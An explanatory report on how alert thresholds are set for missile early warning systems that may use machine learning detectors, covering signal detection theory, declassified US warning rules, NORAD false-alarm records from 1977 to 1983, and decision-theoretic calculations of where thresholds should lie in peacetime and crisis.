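# Setting alert thresholds for machine learning military early warning systems

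## What an alert threshold is and how missile warning works

A military early warning system is a network of sensors, computers and crews meant to detect an attack in time to respond. The most elaborate ones are designed to detect ballistic missiles, and there is a large public record of the American one.

Missile warning systems infer an attack from indirect evidence, such as heat recorded by satellites and echoes recorded by radars. The alert threshold is how strong that evidence must be before the system raises an alarm. A low threshold lets forest fires and training launches set off alarms, while a high one may cause the system to miss a real attack or raise the alarm too late to be of use. Operators must decide where to set the threshold and how much human review to keep. In human review, people check the machine's alarms, and the times when it raises none, before a warning goes further.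 Machine learning software picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand. Using it changes the detector and therefore the work left to people.

### From launch to president

Infrared satellites can detect the heat of an intercontinental ballistic missile's engines while they burn. For half a century, the US relied on its Defense Support Program satellites for this. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026), leaving the work to the newer Space-Based Infrared System. Infrared sensors of this kind also pick up wildfires and volcanic eruptions, which is useful to civilian agencies but means that warning crews have to distinguish these events from missile launches.

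*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, reported that the system of that time began sorting detections by comparing each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can give similar readings. The system had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant detections, a balance the two senators called "a continuing problem".

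*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the redacted text of a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. The instruction divides missile warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens the US or its interests, based on the missile's location and heading. Notification means passing the result to the command centers. In a plain official statement of the threshold problem, the instruction links performance in each role to a rate of "anomalous" reports and describes that link as "adjustable but the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

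People review missile warning data early in the process. A squadron in Colorado runs the infrared satellites, and its crew analyzes and validates the data before sending them on, according to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Force directive. The data go to the Missile Warning Center inside Cheyenne Mountain, also in Colorado, and to the command center of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command. American and Canadian personnel staff the warning center around the clock, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022). During the roughly two-year tenure of a commander who left in May 2026, the center handled more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches, as Shafran reported in *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (2026). NORAD's commander then assesses whether North America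 is under attack, and that assessment goes to the US president and the Canadian government.

Meanwhile, the command posts confer with each other. Hart and Goldwater describe the three levels of conference used in 1980. Duty officers first held a missile display conference to look at the data together. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. The 2011 instruction refers instead to National Event and National Threat conferences, which appear to be their successors. The whole sequence has to finish within the missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes, or less if it is launched from a submarine.

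The warning chain has more than one threshold. The software has one, the crew has another when it decides what to release, and the commander has a third. A loose threshold in the software can be sensible if the later ones are strict, provided the crew and commander have the time and information to apply them.

### Two kinds of sensor

Once the engines burn out, the infrared satellites lose the heat source they were following, and radar has to take over. Large ground radars at sites including Greenland, Britain and Alaska track the missile itself, some minutes after the satellites first report its heat. Confirming a launch with two physically different sensors is called dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater described it as a long-standing "fundamental and critical design feature", and the 2022 directive from Space Operations Command retains the principle, stating that the satellites' outputs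 "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

Requiring both the infrared sensor and the radar to detect an attack reduces false alarms. If a harmless event triggers each sensor one time in 100, for unrelated reasons, both will go off together one time in 10,000. A forest fire is hot but returns no missile-like radar track. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit may produce such a track, as one did in October 1979, but it has no launch plume. The requirement also means that fewer real attacks are confirmed. If each sensor detects 95 attacks in 100, the two together confirm only about 90.

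The check cannot distinguish an attack from a training launch or a space rocket, because these are also hot and solid, and both sensors will correctly detect them. Two sensors can establish that an object is a missile, but whether it is an attack depends on where it is going and, often, on what else is happening in the world. A computer fault downstream of both sensors can also bypass the check.

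Accounts differ on when the two-sensor rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the American system automatically generates an alert when data exceed a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, but only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In the Senate account, satellite data alone were enough to start the first conference. The two accounts are probably both right but describe different stages, with one sensor enough for crews to start work on a warning and two needed before they treat it as confirmed.

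### What a machine learning detector adds

Existing systems are semi-automated, and operators still interpret the incoming data, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes using machine learning to match the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known ones, which is closer to the old method. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) reported that the Pentagon was looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defense.

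Developers train a machine learning detector on many recorded events labeled "missile" or "not missile". The software adjusts its internal weights until its output is high for most of the missiles and low for most of the other events. In use, it takes in the measurements of a new event and returns a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone has to choose the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. This event would raise an alarm if the threshold were 0.8, but not if it were 0.9. A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance of a missile only if somebody has checked that 83% of events with that score turn out to be missiles.

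The detector and the threshold are separate choices. An operator can change the threshold in a second without modifying the detector. But retraining the detector usually shifts its scores, so the same threshold of 0.8 then gives a different mix of errors.

### Four outcomes, two curves

Alert thresholds are based on signal detection theory, which is older than machine learning. The psychologist John Swets borrowed the theory from Second World War radar experts and applied it to human decisions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Much of the early mathematics came from the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021).

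Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of a person on a foggy street who hears what might be footsteps and sees what might be a figure. The clues combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence, and the person decides that someone is there if that number exceeds a criterion. The same scheme describes a missile warning system, with sensor data as the clues and the alert threshold as the criterion.

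A warning system has four possible outcomes. An alarm during an attack is a hit if it comes early enough to act on. If the alarm comes too late or not at all, the result is a miss. An alarm when there is no attack is a false alarm, and if there is neither an attack nor an alarm, the result is a correct silence.

An alert threshold can be drawn as a vertical line on a graph where scores increase from left to right. The graph has two bell-shaped curves. The left one shows how often harmless events get each score, and the right one shows the same for attacks. The curves overlap in the middle because some harmless events look a lot like attacks and some attacks look harmless. Harmless events to the right of the threshold are false alarms, and attacks to the left of it are misses. Moving the threshold right reduces false alarms but increases misses, and moving it left does the opposite.

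Moving the curves further apart would reduce both. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's spread), is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The figures below assume the standard version of the theory, in which both curves have the same width.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless event | False-alarm rate | Attacks missed if d′ = 2 | Attacks missed if d′ = 3 |
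|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 84% | 50% |

Moving down a column reduces one type of error but increases the other, eventually by a lot. With the weaker detector, an operator who wants only about one false alarm per thousand harmless events will miss five attacks in six. Across a row, a better detector misses fewer attacks at the same false alarm rate.

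More evidence has the same effect as a better detector. If two sensors each have a d′ of 2 and err independently, pooling their evidence into one score gives a combined d′ of about 2.8 (each sensor's d′ times the square root of two). With the threshold midway between the peaks, the false alarm and miss rates both fall from 16% to 8%. By contrast, requiring each sensor to pass its own fixed threshold cut false alarms in the earlier example but missed more attacks.

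The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms. It plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A very high threshold puts the detector at the bottom left, where it raises no alarms, true or false. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. A detector that guesses at random stays on the diagonal, while a better detector's curve bulges further towards the top left corner, where it would catch every attack and never raise a false alarm. A common summary is the area under the curve, which Landy shows is the chance that a randomly chosen signal scores higher than a randomly chosen non-signal. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. Because the area averages over all thresholds, it can be high for a detector that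 does poorly at the threshold a warning center would use.

Calculating d′ from results is straightforward when there are enough trials both with and without a signal. In Landy's example, an observer gets 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without one. The hit rate of 78% and the false-alarm rate of 35% give a d′ of 1.17. A missile warning system can collect plenty of trials without a signal, but it has none of an attack on the homeland, so the hit rate has to come from tests, simulations and launches elsewhere. The calculation also assumes bell curves of equal width, and Landy covers cases where the widths differ or the curves are not bell-shaped. A strict threshold sits far out in the tail of the curve for harmless events, where a small error in the assumed shape greatly changes the predicted number of false alarms.

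### False-alarm rate and false-alarm ratio

The false-alarm rate is often confused with the false-alarm ratio. The rate is the share of harmless situations that set off an alarm or, in another common use, the number of false alarms in a given period. The ratio is the share of alarms that are false.

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning it raises an alarm for 1% of harmless events. In a quiet period it classifies 10,000 events, 10 of them attacks. It catches 9 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms, so its false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that are false, is about 92%. In a war it classifies another 10,000 events, 1,000 of them attacks. It catches 900 and raises 90 false alarms, for a ratio of about 9%. The detector, threshold and false-alarm rate are the same in both periods. The ratio fell because the base rate, the share of events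 that are real attacks, rose from 0.1% to 10%. A crew in the quiet period would learn that nearly every alarm is wrong, even though the detector classifies 99% of harmless events correctly.

American strategic warning is the extreme case. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences from January 1979 through June 1980, about eight a month, that command posts held on detections that might have threatened North America. The posts also held 3,703 routine ones and, over roughly the same period, four threat assessment conferences. If each of these conferences counts as an alarm, the number of false alarms per month fell steeply from one stage to the next. The false-alarm ratio was 100% at every stage because no attack came, and it would have been 100% even for a superb detector. The false-alarm rate does reflect how the equipment and crews performed in peacetime, but such records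 cannot show misses.

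## What official rules and records show about existing thresholds

No public document gives the signal strength or score at which an American missile warning system raises an alarm. The government has released some of the related rules, including how fast crews must report, what counts as an error and who may skip a check. Records for 1977 to 1983 also show how often the command posts had to assess a possible attack.

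Most of the rules come from Strategic Command's 2011 instruction SI 534-16, which the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. Censors removed many passages from its 111 pages, and Hayes warns that newer rules may have replaced it. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), a directive on warning to forces in the field, contains earlier versions of several of these rules but also has large gaps.

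### One set of satellites, two thresholds

The 2011 instruction sets different standards for strategic warning, which concerns a missile attack on the homeland, and theater warning, which goes to forces in a region within reach of shorter-range missiles. Strategic warning has to be "unambiguous" because there is "little room for error". Theater missiles arrive so soon after launch that commanders in the field have adopted "assured" warning, which puts timely warning ahead of accuracy. Crews report as fast as they can, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports".

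Theater and strategic warning use the same infrared satellites and the same ground station in Colorado, which sends the two kinds of data over separate networks. So the US already runs one detector at two thresholds, roughly two points on the same ROC curve. Different thresholds make sense because the two warnings lead to different actions. Theater warning mainly helps people take shelter, so a false alarm usually does little harm. It also supports missile interceptors and strikes on launchers, where a mistake could do more harm. A false strategic warning could lead to preparations for nuclear war.

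The timing of human review also differs. In the strategic chain, the command posts confer before a warning reaches the president. In a theater, the crew that first detects a launch immediately opens a voice conference and announces the country of launch and the areas at risk. The first crew is supposed to check the event before releasing it. The Missile Warning Center hears the announcement at the same time as the threatened forces, then polls the other crews, decides whether the data are real, and issues a summary or a cancellation. Holding this second review after the alarm keeps a layer of human review without delaying the warning, and it works as long as people can undo whatever they did in the meantime.

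Hayes objects that the shared satellites and ground stations let a fault or a mistaken report in a theater spread into strategic warning. He also objects to the word "unambiguous", arguing that real information is usually degraded and that procedures that assume otherwise are probably often "misleading if not delusional". His second objection is reasonable, since the same instruction states that anomalous reports can never be eliminated. "Unambiguous" is impossible to meet as a literal standard, and is better read as a demand for a strict threshold and a second kind of sensor.

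### How the rules define an error

The theater rules list four kinds of reporting error, two of which resemble false alarms and misses. A "false report" is one that a crew releases for an event that did not meet the release criteria or did not happen. A "mission failure" occurs when the operator does not release a report of a missile event that met the criteria. The other two are the double release, in which a crew reports one missile as two, and mistyping, such as reporting a theater missile as a strategic one. Mistyping matters because the type of missile prompts particular actions at higher levels of command.

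The release criteria are in effect the crew's alert threshold. If a real missile's signal were too weak to meet them, missing it would not count as a mission failure under this definition, because the operator was right to withhold the report. Because the definitions measure only how faithfully operators apply the threshold, a crew could have a perfect record even if the threshold was so high that the system missed attacks.

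The definition of a false report also changed between the two documents. In 2004 a report counted as false only if it both failed the criteria and described something that had not occurred, but by 2011 either condition was enough.

| What the crew released | False report in 2004? | False report in 2011? |
|---|---|---|
| Real missile, criteria met | No | No |
| Real missile, criteria not met | No | Yes |
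| No missile, criteria met | No | Yes |
| No missile, criteria not met | Yes | Yes |

The change in wording may only be a drafting correction. But under the later wording, a crew that correctly reports a missile on too little evidence has still made a false report. Anyone training a machine learning detector on logged false reports would need to know which wording applied, because some events in a log from 2011 could be real missiles.

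After a false report, the crew sends a cancellation and announces it by voice. If a technical fault caused the error, the crew can shut down its outgoing data until someone fixes it. This stops both false and real reports from that site. The rules have no similar remedy for a missed missile, and the label "mission failure" suggests that theater crews should release a report when in doubt.

The public record does not show how often crews make either error. Censors removed all ten of the instruction's measures of effectiveness for theater warning. They also removed Strategic Command's stated goal from the 2004 directive. The directive's abbreviation list still includes an entry for "probability of detecting", so the missing text probably contains a target hit rate.

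Some misses result from gaps in sensor coverage, whatever the threshold. For strategic warning, the 2011 instruction rates a sensor system green, the best of three grades, if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. Theater warning has a stricter standard for green, which requires two satellites to see the whole area of interest from different angles.

### Two-action release

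In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to send out a theater missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. Unlike the better-known two-person rule, this allows one operator to perform both actions. It is meant to prevent accidental releases and may also give the operator a moment to reconsider, but it does not require any more evidence of an attack.

In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with a single action. The 2004 directive contains an almost identically worded exception. Hayes links it to the short flight times of theater missiles, though pressing a button again can hardly take more than a second or two. The exception removes a guard against slips when operators are under the most pressure and a false report could do the most harm, but a real attack is also more likely then. Without figures on how often the second press has stopped a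 mistaken report, it is hard to say whether the exception is worth having. Under it, a local officer can change one of the conditions for issuing an alarm.

### Conferences at NORAD, 1977 to 1983

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, includes NORAD's counts of its conferences, covering seven years.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
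|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Duty officers met 999 times to discuss possible threats. There were six threat assessment conferences, about one for every 167 meetings, and no missile attack conferences. The 1979 figures match those that Hart and Goldwater gave the Senate, so the table is probably an accurate copy of NORAD's records.

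A conference on a possible threat could start even when the warning system was working correctly. When sensors detected a launch, the Pentagon's command center started a missile display conference, and NORAD's director quickly told the other participants whether North America was in danger, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). Many of the 999 conferences presumably followed foreign launches that the sensors had correctly detected. Mistakes could also start a conference. A declassified memo published by the National Security Archive describes two errors during tests, including one in which a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real.

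Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold, from fewer than one a week in 1977 to about five a week in 1983. Marsh offers three reasons. New sensors picked up fainter signals, and operators had to keep testing and calibrating them. The Soviet Union was testing more missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also revised the criteria for convening a missile display conference.

The third reason means that officials moved a threshold partway through the series. A change in criteria can raise the count even if the sensors and Soviet activity stay the same. Marsh does not describe the new criteria or estimate how much of the rise each reason explains, and there is no count of all the harmless events that the sensors picked up. The sixfold rise in conferences is therefore not evidence that the false-alarm rate rose sixfold.

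The next threshold, for calling a threat assessment conference, seems to have become stricter. Marsh writes that by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably not call one unless the sensor site confirmed what the screens in Cheyenne Mountain showed. From 1977 to 1980, 340 possible threats led to six conferences. At that rate, the 659 possible threats of the next three years would have led to about 12, but they led to none. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. The confirmation rule is one likely explanation. Another is that the revised criteria let more trivial events into the first stage, which would also lower the share that reached a conference.

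Marsh's statement that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six conferences should be treated with some caution. Hart and Goldwater trace one conference to the falling rocket stage of October 1979, which a radar had tracked. Another followed real Soviet launches, as Odom (1980) told the White House the next day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, and the projected path of one launch included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

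She also uses "false alarm" narrowly, to mean a display of missiles heading towards defended territory that leads to a threat assessment conference. By that definition, there were six false alarms in seven years. Other analysts of the time counted every conference on a possible threat and got 999. A false-alarm rate for missile warning means little unless readers know at what stage the alarms were counted.

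Even these records are incomplete. Before June 1980 NORAD did not log false indications caused by computer or communications faults, and its spokesmen could only tell the Senate investigators that they might happen two or three times a year. The public series stops after 1983, and Hayes found no current equivalent. The figures that do come out measure something else. For instance, the 7,700 missile events that the Missile Warning Center handled in about two years are launches and similar events, and the figure doesn't show how many led to an alarm or a conference. Hayes cites a range of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the Colorado ground station, against hundreds in a day during recent wars. If that is right, the base rate of real launches can now change many times over within a week, and an old average would be a poor guide to what crews face.

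### The minutes that a strict threshold costs

More evidence takes longer to collect. Marsh estimated how long each step of the warning process would take and how much time that would leave the president.

In her timeline, satellites flag a possible launch within about 30 seconds. After two minutes, they have supplied the launch point and direction. Computers take another half minute to classify the event as a threat or not. Radar confirmation takes another three to seven minutes, depending on the missile's trajectory, and NORAD's commander then takes about 30 seconds to make an assessment. At the end of the timeline, the armed forces need at least three minutes to send and carry out a launch order. Marsh thinks six is more realistic because a real order would cause shock and confusion.

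The table applies these times to a land-based missile with a flight of 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one with a flight of 12.

| Step completed | Minutes left, land-based missile | Minutes left, submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites report the launch | 28 | 10 |
| Computers label it a threat | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Radar confirms it | 20.5 to 24.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| NORAD's commander assesses it | 20 to 24 | 2 to 6 |
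| **President's time if a launch order takes 3 minutes** | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| **President's time if a launch order takes 6 minutes** | 14 to 18 | 0 |

A president would have 14 to 21 minutes to decide in an attack launched from land, and zero to three minutes in one launched from submarines. The conferences change these figures by only about half a minute, because participants do most of their talking while they wait for the radar.

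These are deadlines for launching American land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. A president who was prepared to absorb the attack and retaliate later, for example with missiles from submarines at sea, would have longer. But if the aim is to launch before the warheads arrive, the requirement for a second sensor can use up all the available time in a submarine attack, so a safeguard against false alarms can cause a miss. Marsh notes that the president could act sooner on the satellite report alone, with only a "low confidence" assessment from NORAD, but that any president would be reluctant to do so.

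Given her estimates, a machine learning detector that classified the satellite data instantly would save the half minute of computer evaluation and perhaps some of the two minutes before it. Most of the delay is the wait for the missile to come into the radar's view, which no classifier can shorten.

Some responses do not have to wait for the president. In Marsh's time the head of Strategic Air Command could order bombers into the air to save them from destruction on the ground. This step had a lower threshold because the bombers could be called back. Until June 1980 the command's duty officer had instructions to alert bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. After false alarms that month, the officer under most conditions had to first compare data arriving directly from the sensors with what NORAD was sending, a short delay that officials accepted even though the alert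 could be undone.

### How a crisis lowers the threshold

According to Marsh, NORAD's commander reported "high confidence" in an attack when more than one family of sensors had confirmed it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, described a looser practice in his 1993 book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*. Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely, and that positive signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the passage in its appendix.

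In quiet times the intelligence is negative, so both the satellites and the radars have to report an attack. In a serious crisis the intelligence may be positive before any sensor has detected anything, and a report from either the satellites or the radars is then enough to meet the two-source requirement. The number of sensor systems that must report an attack falls from two to one without any change to the software or the rule.

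In the earlier example, two independent sensors each react to one harmless event in 100 and detect 95 attacks in 100. Requiring only one sensor to react, instead of both, cuts the share of attacks missed from about 10% to 0.25%, but it raises the false-alarm rate about 200-fold, from one in 10,000 harmless events to about one in 50.

Some lowering of the threshold is reasonable in a crisis, because an attack is more likely and the same sensor reading should count for more. Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence estimate to a Bayesian prior, the probability a person assigns to an event before seeing new evidence. But a two-of-three rule is a crude way to combine that estimate with sensor readings. A false satellite indication is brief and will seldom coincide with a false radar indication, whereas a positive intelligence estimate can last for weeks and coincides with every false indication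 in that time. American forces spent 30 days at raised alert during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. At the 1983 rate, a period that long would include about 21 conferences on possible threats. Few of those events would look much like an attack, but any that did would need only one sensor to reach high confidence.

Blair also reported that NORAD worried about sabotage and jamming, so in a crisis it would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. Under the two-of-three rule, high tension and a broken radar could in principle produce a high-confidence warning even though no sensor had detected a missile. There is no public record of this happening, or of whether NORAD still weighs the evidence this way.

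Barrett and colleagues, summarizing a study edited by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, describe a partial safeguard in Russian practice. In a crisis, the satellite signal may matter less than usual, and the system can send out a missile attack warning on radar data alone. The threshold for the radar data could then be higher, with somewhat stricter criteria for identifying targets and a somewhat longer tracking time.

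## What decision theory says about where to set the threshold

Intelligence about a crisis can justify a lower threshold, but a two-of-three rule doesn't show how much lower. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate this. The best threshold is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the harm from each kind of error multiplied by its probability, then added together. The calculation requires the prior probability of an attack, the harm from a false alarm and from a miss, and the detector's sensitivity, d′.

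### The likelihood-ratio rule

When a sensor reading arrives, the system must either raise an alarm or stay silent. An alarm is a mistake only if there is no attack, so its expected harm is the probability of no attack, given the reading, times the harm from a false alarm. Likewise, the expected harm of staying silent is the probability of an attack, given the reading, times the harm from a miss. An alarm therefore has the lower expected harm when the odds of an attack (its probability divided by the probability of no attack) exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss.

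Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, splits those odds into two parts. One is the odds before the reading, p/(1 − p), where p is the prior probability of an attack. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is under attack than under no attack. Moving the prior odds to the other side gives the rule:

**Alert when the likelihood ratio exceeds [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].**

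Landy derives the same rule from the payoffs of all four outcomes, which makes clear what the two costs mean. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is than a correct silence. The cost of a miss is how much worse it is than a hit, so it includes only the harm that a timely alarm would have prevented. If nobody could do anything useful with a warning, the cost of a miss would be zero, however terrible the attack.

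William Odom, a military aide in the Carter White House, argued against launching missiles on electronic warning because they would hit "empty Soviet silos", according to a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019). If he was right, a prompt launch would gain little even in a real attack, so the threshold for it should be very high.

A threat's rarity is a reason to set the threshold high, but the harm of missing it is often a reason to set it low. In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, bombs are so rare that the screener should require strong evidence, but missing one is so much worse than an unnecessary search that weak evidence should be enough. Missile warning has the same conflict in a more extreme form, and some of its false alarms could also be catastrophic.

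If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the rule becomes a simple formula. A score of x standard deviations above the average harmless event has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β, the right-hand side of the rule, and solving for x gives:

**threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′**

The first term is the midpoint between the two peaks. The second term raises the threshold when β is above 1 and lowers it when β is below 1, and the shift is larger for a weak detector than for a good one.

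By the same rule, a detector that outputs probabilities should alert when the probability of an attack exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed attack. But a machine learning detector's score is often not that probability, because developers tend to train on a far higher proportion of missiles than a warning center would see. If half the training examples were missiles, a score of 0.83 that is calibrated to the training data corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.9. Where only one event in a million is an attack, an event with that score has about a one in 200,000 chance of being an attack.

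### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, suppose a system makes one judgment a minute, attacks come once a century on average, and d′ is 6, far higher than the 2 or 3 of the detectors described earlier. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so p is about one in 52.6 million.

If a false alarm and a missed attack are equally bad, β is about 52.6 million and the threshold is 3 + 17.78/6, or about 5.96. The system then raises 0.00065 false alarms a year, or one in about 1,500 years, but misses 48.5% of attacks. This threshold still minimizes expected loss because attacks are so rare. With a d′ of 3 instead of 6, the threshold would be about 7.4 and the system would catch only about five attacks in a million.

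Now suppose a false alarm is only a millionth as bad as a miss, because the response it sets off does little harm. The threshold falls to about 3.66. The system misses 1% of attacks but raises 66 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 6,700 is real. The table includes two other cases.

| Cost of a false alarm, compared with a miss | Threshold | False alarms | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
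|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much | 7.11 | One in about 3 million years | 87% | Nearly all |
| The same | 5.96 | One in about 1,500 years | 48.5% | 89% |
| A thousandth | 4.81 | One in about 2.5 years | 12% | One in 46 |
| A millionth | 3.66 | 66 a year | 1% | One in 6,700 |

All four rows use the same detector and the same prior. The last row has a very high false-alarm ratio, but its threshold is right for a response that does so little harm when the alarm is false. The calculation assumes that the sixty-sixth false alarm of the year does no more harm than the first, which would be wrong if people respond less to later alarms.

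### A threshold for each response

No single threshold suits all four rows, so each response needs its own. Asking another sensor crew to check its data takes a few minutes, so a weak signal is enough to justify it. Sending bombers into the air takes more resources and could alarm the other side, but they can be recalled, unlike ballistic missiles. NORAD's sequence of conferences roughly follows this logic, with hundreds of minor conferences for every major one.

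The thresholds also depend on each other. A country with bombers in the air or enough submarines safe at sea can retaliate even if it loses its land-based missiles. It gains less by launching those missiles on warning, so its threshold for launching them should be higher. A low threshold for sending up recallable bombers therefore allows a higher threshold for an irrevocable missile launch.

In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe applied the likelihood-ratio rule to an attack on NATO. They estimated an 8.8% annual chance of an attack from records of wars since 1816, and measured costs in expected deaths. They assumed that the system detects every attack, so the likelihood ratio is one divided by the false-alarm probability. They concluded that keeping bombers ready to take off on warning can be rational, because few lives are at risk if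 the warning is false. They found no achievable false-alarm probability low enough to justify retaliation of unlimited scale, but launching on warning could be rational if satellites confirmed a limited attack, such as ten missiles that could each kill at most a million people.

Their general conclusion about graded responses is sound, but their numbers are too lenient. They combine the chance of an attack in a whole year with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 taken from radar target detection, where a system makes many decisions a year. At 8.8% a year, the odds against an attack are about 10 to one for the year but about 6 million to one for any given minute. A system that makes a judgment every minute needs evidence strong enough to outweigh the second figure. They also assume perfect detection, which leaves out missed attacks, one of the two kinds of error a threshold has to balance.

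### What a crisis changes

The research organization RAND notes that analysts generally assume the risk of nuclear use rises with tension between the United States and Russia. In the rule, a higher risk means a higher p and so a lower threshold. If the chance of an attack during a 13-day crisis is 10%, for example, the probability for any given minute is about 280 times higher than in the illustrative calculation.

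If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold falls from 5.96 to 5.02. The share of attacks missed drops from 48.5% to 16%, while the false-alarm rate rises about 200-fold. The chance of any false alarm during the 13 days is still only about one in 200. The size of the change depends on how likely an attack has become, which is not the case under the two-of-three rule.

A crisis can also make false alarms more harmful. Standley and colleagues point out that a false alarm could lead NATO to launch its alert forces, and the enemy would then have to decide whether to launch on warning too. This is more likely when both sides already expect an attack. If the harm from a false alarm rose 280-fold along with p, the two changes would cancel out and the threshold should not change. So a crisis is a good reason to lower the threshold for steps that the other side cannot see, such as calling in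 more staff, but a much weaker reason to lower it for launching weapons.

### Updating on successive signals

A warning center can apply Bayes' rule to each signal as it arrives. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (1995), Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck take this approach to the American nuclear command system. They treat the probability of an attack as a degree of belief that changes with signals from imperfect sensors, such as radars and satellites.

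In the earlier two-sensor example, a positive signal from either sensor has a likelihood ratio of 95, its 95% hit rate divided by its 1% false-alarm rate. With the prior of one in 52.6 million, a positive satellite signal raises the probability of an attack to about one in 550,000, and a positive radar signal then raises it to about one in 5,800. If the radar should have seen the missile but detects nothing, the probability instead falls to about one in 11 million. With the crisis prior, two positive signals raise the probability to about one in 22.

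In peacetime, dual phenomenology with sensors of this quality would therefore fall far short of proving an attack. Real sensors may do much better, especially against a large attack, which would produce hundreds of matching tracks. The multiplication is also valid only if the signals are independent, and they would not be if a computer fault affected both.

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck are mostly concerned with the quality of the probabilities, which rest on so little evidence that they may be "fuzzy". They ask how a prudent decision maker should treat uncertainty about the probabilities when an accidental nuclear attack is possible. The average is enough for someone who only wants to minimize expected loss and has to decide now. If attack rates of one per 100 years and one per 10,000 years seem equally plausible, the right input is about one per 200 years. The spread matters more when there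 is still time to learn which rate is closer to the truth.

### Alerting now or waiting

Waiting for more data is like switching to a better but slower detector. Suppose satellites alone give a d′ of 5, satellites and radar together give 6, and a false alarm is a thousandth as bad as a miss. With the best threshold for each, a system that uses only the satellite data misses 37% of attacks and raises about 0.8 false alarms a year. Waiting for the radar cuts these figures to 12% and 0.4. In this example, waiting is worthwhile unless the warning then comes too late in more than about a third of the attacks that the system detects.

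Crews can raise the alarm at once on a very strong signal, dismiss a very weak one, and wait only when the signal falls in between. The range of signals that justify waiting shrinks as the deadline approaches and disappears at the last moment when a response would still work.

Waiting for confirmation is riskier for some countries than for others. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated how long before the first impact each side would have confirmation from both satellites and radar. The United States would usually have it 20 to 25 minutes before impact. Russia might have it only 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10, because its radars are closer to the likely targets and American submarines can fire from nearby. Podvig's figures for the United States allow more time than Marsh's timeline for a submarine attack because Podvig assumed that Russian submarines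 would stay far from the US coast.

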